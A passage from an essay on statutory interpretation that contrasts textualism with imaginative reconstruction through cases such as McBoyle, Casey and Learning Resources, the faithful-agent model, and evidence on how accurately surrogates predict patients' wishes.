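Textualist readings are hard to check too. In *The Absence of Method in Statutory Interpretation*, Easterbrook (2017) discusses a handbook in which Scalia and the lexicographer Bryan Garner approve fifty-seven canons. He concedes that the canons aren't an algorithm, because Scalia and Garner repeatedly warn that one canon or another isn't definitive and that context matters. Two textualists could easily disagree about whether a seaplane is a boat, but they would mostly disagree about published texts and ordinary usage, which the pilot's lawyer can look up more easily than the attitudes of dead legislators.

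### Stopping where the words stop

Under Easterbrook's rule, a statute applies only if it expressly addresses the question or "commits the matter to the common law," meaning that it leaves judges to develop the law themselves, as he thinks the Sherman Act does. The Lake Lamps Act, with its single lamp and fixed fine, doesn't seem to give judges that role. The state would therefore have to show that the Act expressly addresses seaplanes, and it would probably fail.

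Posner thought this rule would weaken legislatures, because judges would make the policy under broad statutes and narrow statutes would reach only the cases legislators had foreseen. Easterbrook defended the rule partly by arguing that limited government supports a presumption that people's own arrangements stand unless the law expressly displaces them. Posner called the presumption ideological. He was right that it doesn't follow from a duty to be a faithful agent, because a legislature that wanted extensive regulation wouldn't want its agents to presume against regulation.

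The words of a statute can also cover more than anyone would like. Posner imagined a law against bringing vehicles into a park and a veterans' group that installs a working tank there as a memorial. A tank is a vehicle, so a judge who looked only at the words might have to convict the veterans. Posner guessed that Easterbrook would avoid this by treating the statute as unclear in context. That is sensible, but if context can make "vehicle" unclear, judges will disagree about which cases the words cover.

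### Holmes and the stolen aeroplane

Another reason for judges to keep to a statute's words is that people have to obey it. In *McBoyle v. United States*, Holmes (1931) considered the case of McBoyle, who had taken a stolen aeroplane from Illinois to Oklahoma. The trial court had sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him $2,000 under a 1919 law against moving stolen motor vehicles between states. The law covered cars, trucks, motorcycles and "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails."

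An aeroplane literally fits that phrase. Holmes admitted that "vehicle" can mean something that travels by air, but thought that in everyday speech it calls up a picture of a thing moving on land. Aeroplanes were well known in 1919, yet nobody had mentioned them in the congressional reports or debates. Although criminals seldom study the law before they steal, he wrote, it is reasonable to give the world fair warning, in language that ordinary people understand, of what the law will do if someone crosses a line. The Court therefore refused to extend the statute on the speculation that Congress would "very likely" have used broader words if it had thought of aircraft.

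Congress added aircraft to the law in 1945, so the speculation may well have been sound. But Holmes's argument doesn't require it to be wrong, because even if every member of the 1919 Congress would have voted to include aircraft, McBoyle couldn't have learned that from the statute.

Holmes's opinion in *Johnson v. United States* (1908), written twenty-three years earlier, seems to support the opposite view. He wrote that a court doesn't do its duty if it tells the legislature, "We see what you are driving at, but you have not said it," and then carries on as before. Posner quotes this passage in support of his own approach.

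The two opinions are easier to reconcile given that Holmes extended a statute to protect an accused man in *Johnson* but refused to extend one to imprison a defendant in *McBoyle*. Johnson was accused of hiding property in his bankruptcy, and the prosecution had used the schedules of assets that he was obliged to file. A federal statute barred prosecutors from using a party's own pleadings, or evidence obtained from him in court proceedings, in a criminal case against him. Holmes read the statute to cover the schedules.

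The seaplane pilot can rely on *McBoyle*, though a ten-dollar fine is much less serious than three years in prison. Fair warning matters less when a city has already lost a civil rights suit and the only question is how much of the winner's legal costs it must pay. Posner and Scalia disagreed directly over such a question.

### The breakdancers' experts

In the 1980s, breakdancers and other street performers successfully sued Chicago over an ordinance that restricted their performances. They had paid almost $10,000 to two experts, a police commissioner and the sociologist William Whyte. A 1976 act allowed courts in many civil rights cases to make the loser pay the winner "a reasonable attorney's fee as part of the costs." Under the general rules on costs, a witness received $30 a day.

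Posner (1989), in *Friedrich v. City of Chicago*, held that the city had to pay the experts. He accepted that an expert isn't an attorney, but pointed out that a paralegal isn't one either, and the Supreme Court had just allowed paralegals' fees under the same act. He wrote that if courts had already applied a law about sheep to goats, nobody could exclude ostriches merely by saying that an ostrich isn't a sheep.

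He then reconstructed what Congress had wanted. In *Alyeska* (1975), the Supreme Court had stopped federal courts from making losers pay such fees on the courts' own authority. Congress passed the 1976 act to restore the practice in civil rights cases, and a Senate committee assured members in its report that the bill created "no startling new remedy." Before *Alyeska*, courts had sometimes made losers pay for experts as well as lawyers. Congress passed the act on the last day of its term, so it may have left experts out because of haste.

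An appendix to the House committee's report counted against Posner's reading. It listed five statutes that mentioned expert fees, which suggests that Congress knew how to include them. Posner answered that all five were environmental laws, where the need for technical experts was too obvious to overlook. A sponsor had also said on the House floor that the fee would include "all incidental and necessary expenses." This helped the breakdancers, but Posner gave it little weight because floor debates are poorly attended and members can add to the record afterwards.

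Posner asked whether Congress would have added experts if someone had pointed out that the bill didn't mention them. He thought it would, partly because he could think of no reason to leave them out. Experts often spend their time teaching a lawyer the subject. If the loser didn't have to pay for that, the lawyer would have an incentive to learn it alone, usually less efficiently. Posner said he would have decided differently if the act had been a hard-fought compromise on the point, but the city hadn't argued that it was. He said his reading completed the statute and did "not enlarge" it.

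Few reconstructions have so much to work with. Posner had to go back only thirteen years, and Congress had stated its aim clearly.

### Scalia's answer and Stevens's dissent

The Supreme Court rejected his conclusion sixteen months later in *West Virginia University Hospitals, Inc. v. Casey* (1991). A hospital in Morgantown had won a suit against Pennsylvania officials over Medicaid payments, and it wanted more than $100,000 for the accountants and doctors who had helped with the case. Six justices refused to award the money.

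Scalia, writing for the majority, found at least thirty-four federal statutes that mentioned expert fees separately from attorney's fees, including one on toxic substances that Congress had passed just over a week before the 1976 act. If "attorney's fee" already covered experts, those statutes contained unnecessary words. Courts before 1976 had also treated the two as separate expenses. He thought paralegals were different because lawyers had traditionally included the cost of such help in their hourly rates.

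The hospital argued that Congress had forgotten about experts, and that the Court should ask what Congress would have decided if it had considered them. Scalia said this argument "profoundly mistakes our role," and quoted Posner's opinion in *Friedrich* as an example of it. He wrote that when an earlier Congress was less generous than a later one, a judge has no more reason to say that the earlier Congress forgot than that it "felt differently." A judge who says it forgot is therefore expressing her own preference for the later policy.

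This is a good objection to the test in *Friedrich*. Posner could think of no reason for Congress to exclude experts' fees, but that is only weak evidence of what several hundred legislators would have thought. Scalia's evidence is also limited, because his thirty-four statutes show how Congress usually wrote when it wanted losers to pay for experts, but not that anyone chose to exclude those fees on the last day of the 1976 session.

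Scalia also said that when a statute really is ambiguous, judges should choose the permissible meaning that fits best with the rest of the law, including statutes passed later. He admitted that the enacting legislators can't have had later statutes in mind. A textualist judge may therefore give a statute a meaning that the legislators who passed it never considered, as long as the words allow it. Scalia wanted that judge to make the law coherent, whereas Posner wanted her to carry out the legislators' plan.

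Justice John Paul Stevens dissented, joined by Justices Thurgood Marshall and Harry Blackmun. He compared the act to a will that doesn't mention the estate lawyer's fee. The author might have thought it unnecessary to mention the fee, or overlooked it, but surely hadn't decided that the lawyer should work for nothing. Stevens wrote that Congress could correct the Court's mistakes, but that the Court did the country a disservice by making Congress restate its purpose "in more precise English" after an oversight. He added that only time would tell whether the majority had read the will of Congress correctly. Scalia replied that a later amendment would prove nothing, because the Court looks for the will that Congress set down in a particular enactment, not a prediction of the next one.

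Posner's court, the Seventh Circuit, then had to apply *Casey* to the breakdancers' case. In a short unpublished order, *Friedrich v. City of Chicago* (1993), it told the trial judge to allow $30 a day for their experts.

### What Congress did in 1991

Congress responded to *Casey* within about eight months. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 let courts include expert fees in the attorney's fee in suits under Title VII, which covers discrimination at work. It did the same for suits under section 1981, which forbids racial discrimination in contracts, and under section 1981a, a new provision on damages for intentional discrimination in employment.

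The Act left out section 1983, the general law that people use to sue state and local officials for violating their federal rights. The hospital and the breakdancers had both sued under section 1983, so neither could have recovered experts' fees under the new provision.

The 1991 Act gives Stevens some support, since Congress quickly rejected the majority's result for an important group of civil rights cases. But it is poor evidence of what Congress wanted in 1976. Fifteen years of elections separated the two Congresses, and the later one was voting on a package. Easterbrook points out that the Act overturned several decisions that had favoured employers, but also capped damages and changed some decisions that had favoured workers. He thinks the provisions that helped workers couldn't have passed without the others. A judge who asked only what Congress thought about expert fees would miss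 what supporters of those fees gave up to get them.

The omission of section 1983 is awkward for Posner, who could think of no reason to exclude experts in such suits. But state and local governments often pay when the plaintiff wins, and some members of Congress may not have wanted to increase those governments' bills. Or the drafters may have left section 1983 alone because the Act was mostly about employment. A judge who favoured expert fees could even claim that the Congress of 1991 had forgotten section 1983, and then repeat Posner's argument. Nobody ever asked the Congress of 1976 Posner's question, so the events after *Casey* can't show whether he was right about it.

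### The Supreme Court since *Casey*

Scalia returned to the subject in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010). Australians who had bought an Australian bank's shares outside the United States sued in New York for fraud, alleging that the bank's mortgage business in Florida had produced false figures. The American law on securities fraud didn't specify whether it applied to shares bought abroad. For about forty years, appeals courts had tried to work out what Congress would have wanted and developed tests based on how much of the fraud happened in the United States or affected people there.

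Scalia called the results "judicial-speculation-made-law" and thought them unpredictable. "Rather than guess anew in each case," he wrote, the Court would presume that a statute doesn't apply abroad unless Congress clearly indicates that it does. Legislators can draft with a fixed presumption in mind. Within a month Congress passed a provision meant to restore the older tests, but only for cases that the government brings, so it didn't help private investors.

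*Henson v. Santander* (2017) is closer to the seaplane example. A 1977 law covers firms that regularly collect debts owed to "another." Later, firms began to buy defaulted debts in large numbers and collect them for themselves. The borrowers argued that this business had hardly existed in 1977 and that Congress would have regulated it. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for a unanimous Court, answered that judges may never rewrite a valid statute based on "speculation about what Congress might have done" if it had faced a question it never faced.

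In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), Justice Samuel Alito reconstructed what Congress would have wanted but refused to act on it. The Court held that a bump stock, a device that lets a semi-automatic rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun, doesn't turn the rifle into a machine gun under federal law. Alito agreed, though he had little doubt that the Congress that wrote the definition would have seen no material difference between a machine gun and a rifle with a bump stock. He followed the text and said that Congress could change it. In *Hively*, Posner had also set aside a reconstruction he was confident in, but he did so to modernise the statute.

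Keeping to the words sometimes produces the broader reading. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), six justices held that Title VII protects gay and transgender workers. Gorsuch accepted that the legislators of 1964 might not have expected this, but wrote that the limits of the drafters' imagination "supply no reason to ignore the law's demands." Alito, in dissent, accused the majority of updating an old statute while claiming to follow its text.

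The Court hasn't always been so strict. *King v. Burwell* (2015) concerned tax credits for people who buy health insurance through an exchange "established by the State." Over Scalia's dissent, Chief Justice John Roberts found the phrase ambiguous in context and read it to cover exchanges set up by the federal government, because the other reading would have wrecked the insurance markets that Congress was trying to improve. In *Stanley v. City of Sanford* (2025), a dispute over a disabled retiree's health benefits, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson made the reverse of Easterbrook's complaint, arguing in dissent that judges who refuse to ask what Congress was trying to achieve find it easier to follow their own preferences.

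Judges still ask the counterfactual question in one area of law, where they can hardly avoid it. After the Court strikes down part of a statute, it must decide what happens to the rest, and it traditionally asks whether Congress would have wanted the rest to stand alone. In a 2020 case about automated telephone calls, Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for three justices that courts are "not well equipped to imaginatively reconstruct a prior Congress's hypothetical intent." He relied instead on a strong presumption that the rest of the statute survives. But the most natural defence of that presumption is that a legislature would usually rather keep most of a law than lose all of it, which is itself a guess about what legislators would have wanted.

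## In what sense a judge is the legislature's agent

Easterbrook calls the judge an honest agent of Congress, and Posner compares the judge to a platoon commander taking orders from a superior. Both think a judge owes the legislature obedience, yet Easterbrook would let the seaplane pilot go and Posner might fine him. A duty that can lead two careful judges to opposite results is probably too vague to decide the case.

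*Faithful agent theories of interpretation*, a post on the regulation blog Notice & Comment, argues that the phrase "faithful agent" obscures more than it explains, because there are many kinds of agent. Estate agents and lawyers are both agents, for example, but they have different powers. An estate agent can show the house and pass on offers, but usually can't accept one. A lawyer chooses which questions to ask a witness without consulting the client, but only the client can decide to settle. A lawyer who called the client before every question would be a bad agent, and so would an estate agent who sold the house at whatever price she thought fair.

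Administrative agencies, the government bodies that carry out many statutes, are a closer comparison. They too are supposed to be faithful agents of Congress, but the Notice & Comment piece points out that they may pursue their own policy preferences when they interpret a statute, while courts may not. Suppose the legislature of 1895 had set up a Lake Commission to run the Lake Lamps Act. The commission might have required lamps on seaplanes because it thought them a good idea. The judge couldn't do that, though she reads the same words and serves the same legislature, so the difference must come from their jobs. The piece concludes that people who call federal courts faithful agents are making a claim about the judicial power in Article III of the Constitution.

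A judge is not an agent in the ordinary legal sense. In American law, an agent agrees to act on a principal's behalf and under the principal's control, but Congress can't order a judge to decide a pending case for one side. Anyone who argues from agency therefore has to explain which parts of the relationship apply to judges, starting with who the principal is.

### Four candidates for the principal

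The enacting legislature is the obvious candidate for the judge's principal, because it gave the instruction. But in private law an agent's authority normally ends when the principal dies, and the Lake Lamps Act is still in force although every member of the 1895 legislature is dead. A company whose directors have all changed is a better comparison, because its staff keep following the old board's standing orders until the new board withdraws them. However, an employee who was unsure about an old order would ask the present directors what they wanted instead of trying to imagine what the former directors would have said.

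The company comparison therefore favours the sitting legislature. The legislators of 1925 know what a seaplane is, and they answer to living voters. But a legislature gives orders by passing statutes, and the 1925 legislature has passed none about seaplanes. A judge who followed its unenacted wishes would let it make law without a vote, and would risk the favouritism that worried Blackstone.

The Constitution settles, at most, whom a judge must obey and when. Some people would still call the judge its agent rather than the legislature's, because judges swear to support it and refuse to apply statutes that violate it, which an agent of the legislature alone could hardly do. But a constitution has no wishes, so a judge can't decide how to treat seaplanes by asking what the Constitution would have wanted.

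The judge could instead be an agent of the public. Amy Coney Barrett, now a Supreme Court justice, defended this view as a law professor in *Congressional Insiders and Outsiders* (2017). She distinguished judges who read a statute as an insider would, with knowledge of how Congress works and drafts, from judges who read it as an ordinary English speaker would. She put textualists among the outsiders because they see themselves as agents of the people and not of Congress. This explains why a textualist is unmoved by proof that the legislature of 1895 would have voted ninety to ten for lamps on seaplanes. A textualist undertakes to apply the law as a member of the public would read it, not to carry out the legislators' wishes.

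The best reply to Barrett is that the public chose legislators to make these decisions and seldom reads the statutes they pass. Specialists write a rule about the costs of litigation for lawyers, and an outsider who misses a drafting convention will misread it. Her view is most convincing for statutes that ordinary people must obey without legal advice, such as the Lake Lamps Act.

These candidates can be compatible. A shop owner might hire a manager and a cashier, and tell the cashier to follow the manager's written orders. The cashier works for the owner and has to obey the manager only to the extent the owner said to. If the public is like the owner, the legislature like the manager and the judge like the cashier, it makes sense that judges obey statutes, insist that they come in the proper form, and refuse those that exceed the legislature's powers. But the cashier also needs the owner's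 instructions for when a written order doesn't fit the case, and the Constitution contains no rules for reading statutes.

### How agency law reads an instruction

Agency law has such a rule. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) summarizes American agency law for the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Its chief drafter was Deborah DeMott, a law professor. Under section 2.02, an agent may do what the principal's words or conduct state or imply, along with whatever is necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives. This authority depends on how the agent reasonably understands the principal's words, conduct and objectives when she decides what to do.

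If the agent knows what the principal meant by an expression, that meaning governs. Otherwise she has to read the instruction as a reasonable person in her position would, given the context, the circumstances she has notice of, and her duty of loyalty.

Lieber's servant illustrates this. If he knows that the housekeeper only ever uses "soupmeat" to mean shin of beef, he must buy shin, whatever a dictionary says. If he gets to the shop and finds that the price of beef has tripled, he asks what a sensible servant who knew this household would take her to want, given everything he has learned since she spoke.

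This differs from textualism because the servant may rely on private knowledge and on the housekeeper's aims. It also differs slightly from imaginative reconstruction. Suppose the housekeeper has secretly decided to stop serving meat if it gets expensive. If the servant had asked her about the new price, she would have told him to buy nothing. But he could not have known that, so if he reasonably bought the beef, he acted within his authority.

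The rule helps judges because it can give an answer even when the majority preferences of a hundred legislators form a cycle. In that case there may be no fact about what they would have decided, but the judge can still ask how a reasonable agent would understand the instruction they gave. The rule doesn't tell her how much evidence she may consider, however. A servant naturally uses what he knows of the household, whereas textualists and Posner disagree about whether a judge may use committee reports to learn about the legislature.

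DeMott has argued in later work that the duty of loyalty applies to reading instructions as well as carrying them out. A servant whose cousin is a butcher can't read "soupmeat" generously to help his cousin. Judges rarely stand to gain money from a reading, but they often have policy views, and the same principle should stop a judge from choosing a reading because she likes the result.

Courts have often read an agent's authority narrowly. Justice Gorsuch collected examples in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), a U.S. Supreme Court case about tariffs. In one, an agent had authority to sell casks of whiskey but not to promise the buyer compensation if someone later seized them. In another, from 1827, an English merchant had empowered his agent to act in all his affairs as the merchant could in person, but the court held that the agent couldn't accept certain debts in the merchant's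 name. In a third, from 1841, the manager of a mine borrowed money on the owner's credit to deal with an emergency. The court held that he had no authority to do so because borrowing was not part of the usual way of running a mine.

The mine is the closest of these to an unforeseen case, since the owner might well have wanted the loan. Agents had more latitude under an earlier version of the Restatement. In an unforeseen situation, if the agent couldn't practicably reach the principal, he could do what he reasonably believed necessary to prevent substantial loss. Posner's platoon commander would easily satisfy that test, but the judge probably wouldn't, because nobody suffers a substantial loss if the state fails to collect ten dollars from a pilot.

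But in these cases, narrow reading protected a principal from the cost of an agent's decisions, since the owner had to repay the lender if the manager had authority. A judge's narrow reading doesn't protect the legislature in this way, because the pilot bears the consequences when a judge misreads the Lake Lamps Act. The pilot's interest may justify a narrow reading, as it did in *McBoyle*, but the reason would be fairness to him, not loyalty to the legislature.

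### Presumptions that serve other values

Barrett had raised a related difficulty in *Substantive Canons and Faithful Agency* (2010). Substantive canons are presumptions that protect some value, whether or not they help to show what the legislature meant. For example, courts read doubtful criminal statutes in favour of the accused and require clear words before they let anyone sue the government. A judge who accepts a less natural reading to protect such a value isn't carrying out the legislature's instruction as well as she could.

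Barrett thought this was a problem for textualists, who claim to be faithful agents but use many of these presumptions. She resolved it by treating a judge's duty to the legislature as limited by the judge's duty to the Constitution. A presumption that protects a constitutional value can therefore justify a less natural reading, but only one that the words can support.

One reply is that judges who apply the presumptions aren't being disloyal, because legislators write with the presumptions in mind. The legislature of 1895 could expect courts to give a narrow reading to a law that imposed fines, so that reading is part of what it enacted. This argument works for old, stable presumptions but can't justify one that courts invented after the legislature acted. It is also only as strong as the evidence that legislators knew about the presumption, and Posner raised this problem with the canons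 in general.

### Partners, helpmates and editors

Other scholars think the agent model is too narrow. Staszewski's *Statutory Interpretation as Contestatory Democracy* (2013) describes a group who regard courts as the legislature's cooperative partners. Among them is William Eskridge, a law professor who argued in the 1980s that judges should interpret statutes dynamically, in light of later changes in law and society. Eskridge still compared the judge to an agent, but one in a continuing relationship, who receives general orders and must keep applying them as conditions change.

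Suppose the housekeeper goes abroad for ten years and leaves the servant a standing order to buy soupmeat every Monday. In the fourth year, the family doctor forbids the father to eat beef. A servant who kept buying beef would be following the order badly, and most principals would want him to buy chicken. But if the servant reads a pamphlet and decides that nobody should eat meat, he has no authority to serve vegetable soup instead. Eskridge's judge has to tell these situations apart, and judges may disagree about which one a case such as *Hively* resembles.

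The comparison also depends on the principal noticing what the agent does. If the housekeeper gets a letter each month about the meals and never objects, the servant can reasonably take her silence as approval. Most legislators never hear how courts have applied an old statute, and those who do may lack the votes to change it, so a judge can infer much less from their silence.

Fallon (2019), in *The Statutory Interpretation Muddle*, attacks the assumption that a judge can understand a statute in the way people understand one another in conversation. He imagines two parents who agree to tell their daughter Carol that she is grounded for two weeks. They mention an exception for school activities but don't mention church or music lessons. If Carol later asks one parent about church while the other is away, that parent can safely say yes, because both parents took that exception for granted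 as part of what they meant.

Fallon argues that legislators typically share no single intention about a disputed provision, and that some may not have read it. He thinks textualists and purposivists both know this but invent an intention anyway, which textualists call "objective." In his view, they really disagree about which invented meaning would make the exercise of government power most legitimate. He concludes that courts have to be "helpmates to the legislature, not just faithful agents."

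He is probably right that many disputed statutes have no shared meaning for a judge to find, but the agent model can still apply. Agents of large companies follow board resolutions that the directors supported for different reasons. Section 2.02 requires only that an agent's understanding of the instruction be reasonable, not that everyone who gave it had the same intention. Unlike judges, though, a company's agents can usually ask the board what it meant. "Helpmate" is also a problematic word because helping someone requires some idea of what they are trying to do, and a judge who decides for herself what help the legislature needs goes well beyond helping it.

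Staszewski objects to the faithful-agent model on democratic grounds. The model makes an unelected judge's power look harmless by assuming that elected legislators have made all the important choices and that the judge only carries them out. He argues that legislators foresee too little and write too ambiguously to have made all these choices, and that they leave many of them to administrative agencies. He also cites political scientists who have questioned how well voters can hold legislators to account for their policies.

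Staszewski replaces the model with an idea from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who thinks people are free only if nobody has the power to dominate them arbitrarily. Elections help because officials who ignore most voters lose office, but elections don't protect minorities. So Pettit adds a right to contest a public decision before an impartial body that takes everyone's interests equally into account. In this sense, voters are the laws' indirect authors, and individuals who bring challenges are their editors. Staszewski treats a lawsuit over the meaning of a statute as such a challenge. Courts should ordinarily respect the legislature's decision if it has explicitly settled the point. If neither the legislature nor an agency has given the point reasoned attention, the judge has a larger editorial role and must give reasons that people with opposing interests could accept.

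On this view, the seaplane pilot is entitled to have someone consider his interests before he pays, because the legislators of 1895 couldn't consider the interests of pilots. The other models don't include this entitlement. The judge would have to explain why a lamp is a fair burden on an aircraft, not just guess what those legislators would have wanted.

An editor normally works for someone who can reject the changes, which weakens the comparison with a judge. If a judge decides that reasonable pilots and rowers could both accept a lamp on the wing, the legislature can undo her decision only by passing another statute. Scalia and Garner, who think the original meaning of the text is the only basis for interpretation compatible with democracy, would add that the approach gives judges far too much discretion. Staszewski answers that democracy involves more than voting. That is a fair answer,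 but it supports the pilot's right to a hearing better than it supports the judge's power to write the rule.

### The babysitter and the credit card

A federal statute allowed the Secretary of Education to "waive or modify" the rules of student loan programmes in a national emergency. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the statute did not allow him to cancel $430 billion of student debt. The Court relied partly on the major questions doctrine, under which the executive branch must point to clear authorisation from Congress before it exercises a power of great economic and political importance.

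Barrett agreed and wrote separately to explain why a textualist could accept the doctrine. She described a parent who leaves young children with a babysitter for the weekend, hands over a credit card and says, "Make sure the kids have fun." The babysitter takes them to an out-of-town amusement park, where they spend two days on rollercoasters and a night in a hotel. Barrett thought the trip might be consistent with the literal words but almost certainly went beyond a reasonable understanding of them. The parent had authorised ice cream or a film, and people would expect the parent to say more to authorise a trip that large.

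She added that context could change the answer. The parent might have left amusement park tickets on the counter, shown the babysitter where the suitcases were, or mentioned a budget of $2,000 for the weekend. It would also matter if the babysitter had taken the children on such trips before, or was their grandmother.

Barrett's reasoning is close to section 2.02. She asks how a sensible babysitter would understand this parent, taking into account circumstances the parent never mentioned. Imaginative reconstruction would probably give the same result, but by having the babysitter ask whether the parent would have agreed to the trip. If the parent is unusually relaxed and would have been delighted, Posner's question favours going, while Barrett's favours staying at home unless the babysitter has some sign of the parent's attitude.

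Capozzi (2025) also argues that the doctrine reflects how readers "would expect important powers to be delegated," a claim that researchers can test. Tobia, Walters and Slocum (2024), in *Major Questions, Common Sense?*, presented Barrett's example to ordinary Americans, most of whom did not think the babysitter had broken the parent's instruction.

This is good evidence against the claim that ordinary English speakers understand the parent's words to include the limit. It is weaker evidence about the babysitter's authority, because someone can think that she broke no instruction but should still have phoned the parent before booking a hotel. Section 2.02 is about what a reasonable babysitter would think the parent wanted, which a yes-or-no answer about breaking an instruction doesn't fully capture. People's views about babysitters also don't show how they would read a grant of power to a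 cabinet secretary.

The example also doesn't fit the judge's own position well. The babysitter corresponds to the Secretary of Education, who received the power and used it. The judge is more like a neighbour whom the parent and the babysitter ask to decide whether the trip was allowed. The neighbour can be loyal to the parent only by reading the instruction accurately. If she invents extra limits to restrain babysitters, she may withhold authority that the parent wanted to give.

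### The babysitter in the tariff case

In *Learning Resources*, decided in February 2026, the justices returned to the example. A 1977 law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, lets the President "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property in a declared emergency. President Trump used it to impose tariffs on goods from most of the world. Importers had paid more than $200 billion, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026). The Court held, six to three, that the law did not authorise tariffs.

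Gorsuch agreed with the result but rejected Barrett's account of the babysitter. Children do have fun on rollercoasters, he wrote, so the words alone can't rule the trip out. He thought the limit came from a rule about delegated power, which requires an agent to have clear permission to do something extraordinary. If the parent had said the same thing to the children's other parent, the trip might have been fine. He doubted that the answer would be the same in a kibbutz, where the community raises children together. He argued that the answer seems like common sense to many Americans only because they have absorbed a strong norm about babysitters.

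The survey is a problem for Gorsuch too, because a norm that deeply rooted should have led more people to say that the babysitter broke the instruction. His examples also don't show that the norm is separate from the instruction's meaning. Under section 2.02, a reasonable agent considers her relationship with the principal when she works out what the principal meant, so a father and a babysitter can reasonably understand the same sentence differently.

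Barrett replied that Gorsuch had attacked "a straw man," since she had never claimed that common sense alone explained all the Court's decisions. She thought they might differ only about how clear Congress has to be. As she understood him, he would require Congress to speak precisely to any major power it delegates, while she would accept less obvious clues. She didn't return to her babysitter example, but in it she would count the suitcases as a clue, and he would probably want the parent to mention the trip.

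She also asked what entitles a judge to go further. If the Constitution allows Congress to give the President a power, she wrote, "who are we to get in the way?" Gorsuch answered that the doctrine is "pro-Congress." A private principal who dislikes what an agent has done can withdraw the agent's authority. But once the Court reads a doubtful statute to give the President a power, Congress may find it almost impossible to take the power back, because he can veto the bill. This is a serious practical reason to protect Congress from mistakes by reading such grants narrowly, but it doesn't show what Congress meant in 1977.

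Chief Justice Roberts wrote the main opinion, and only Gorsuch and Barrett joined the part that applied the doctrine. He thought it unlikely that Congress would have given away its power to tax in vague language, and relied partly on "a practical understanding of legislative intent." No President had used the Act for tariffs in almost fifty years, which is the kind of clue Barrett had in mind when she asked whether the babysitter had taken such trips before.

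Justice Elena Kagan and two colleagues reached the same result without the doctrine. She counted nine verbs and eleven kinds of transaction in the Act's grant of power, which made ninety-nine possible actions, and none of the ninety-eight besides regulating imports raised revenue. Justice Jackson joined her but also wrote separately, in the manner of Barrett's insider. She objected that Roberts was speculating about what Congress would likely have intended when the committee reports already showed that it meant to let the President freeze and control foreign-owned property. The three dissenters thought that the power to regulate imports plainly included tariffs.

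## Guessing, declining to act, or leaving the question to the legislature

A babysitter who isn't sure whether she may take the children to an amusement park can guess what the parent would say and act on that, stay at home, or phone and ask. A judge with an unclear statute has roughly the same options. Posner would have her guess, like the platoon commander with the garbled order. Easterbrook would have her hold the statute inapplicable unless it expressly addresses the question. She could also try to get an answer from the legislature, although she can't simply ask it directly.

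If a judge may guess, decline to act, or leave the question to the legislature, her choice depends largely on how often guesses are right and how burdensome it is to ask the legislature. Researchers have collected some evidence on both.

### A model of the choice

Let *p* be the chance that a guess is right, *L* the loss if it is wrong, *D* the loss from doing nothing, and *c* the loss from asking. If a right guess causes no loss, an agent who guesses can expect to lose (1 − *p*) × *L*. Guessing is better than doing nothing when that amount is less than *D*, or equivalently, when *p* is greater than 1 − *D*/*L*. Likewise, guessing is better than asking when *p* is greater than 1 − *c*/*L*.

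Suppose a wrong guess does 50 units of harm, doing nothing does 15, asking does 5 and a correct guess does none. The agent should guess rather than do nothing if she is more than 70% likely to be right (1 − 15/50). She should guess rather than ask only if she is more than 90% likely to be right (1 − 5/50).

| Chance the guess is right | Expected loss from guessing | Loss from doing nothing | Cost of asking |
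|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| 80% | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| 95% | 2.5 | 15 | 5 |

Asking always leads to a smaller loss than doing nothing in this example, so the 70% threshold matters only to an agent who can't ask. A platoon commander whose guess is 80% likely to be right should call his superior if his radio works and act on the guess if it doesn't. Both thresholds rise with the loss from a wrong guess. If that loss were 150, the agent would need to be 90% sure to act rather than do nothing, and almost 97% sure to act without asking.

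The numbers are invented, and the model is only an illustration. It treats every wrong guess as equally bad, though a needless frontal attack is much worse than a needless detour. It assumes that there is a right answer to guess, which may be false if the legislators' preferences are cyclical, and that whoever asks will get a reply. It is also irrelevant to a textualist, who thinks a judge shouldn't enforce unenacted wishes even when *p* is 1.

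A court can't really do nothing, either, because letting the seaplane pilot go is also a guess about what the legislature of 1895 would have wanted. If the legislature would have let him go too, the release does no harm. Suppose a mistaken fine does 50 units of harm and a mistaken release does 15. The judge should then fine him only if she is more than 77% sure (50/65) that the legislature would have wanted it.

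### How often people guess right

Judges rarely find out whether a reconstruction was correct, because nobody can question the legislature of 1895. Medicine offers a better test. When a patient is too ill to decide about treatment, doctors often ask a surrogate, who is a relative or someone the patient has named, to choose as the patient would have chosen.

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006) pooled sixteen studies of how accurately surrogates predict patients' choices. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* explains the method. Researchers described situations in which the patient could no longer decide, such as a coma after a major stroke. Patients said whether they would want treatments such as a ventilator, and the surrogates separately predicted their answers. Across 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the surrogates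 predicted correctly about 68% of the time.

In the model, a guess with a 68% chance of being right has an expected loss of 16, slightly worse than doing nothing. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review, found a median accuracy of 71%, which would make guessing slightly better. But a surrogate needs to know her own chance of being right, and she can't learn much about it from an average when accuracy in the studies reviewed ranged from 33% to 100%.

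Even a high accuracy rate can be misleading. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, researchers asked 200 pairs of patients and surrogates about treatment for a stroke. Surrogates correctly predicted whether the patient would accept a clot-dissolving drug 96% of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients said yes, so a stranger who always answered "yes" would have been right 97.5% of the time. When the choice was between the drug and a procedure to remove the clot, surrogates were right 87% of the time, while a stranger who always predicted refusal of the procedure would have been right 90.5% of the time. The surrogates' personal knowledge seems to have added very little.

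Surrogates make these errors partly because their own wishes influence their guesses, much as judges may imagine legislators who think as they do. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people believed they should respect their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely put their own aside. Some surrogates aren't trying to reconstruct the patient's preferences at all. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates thought more about the patient's well-being than about the patient's preferences.

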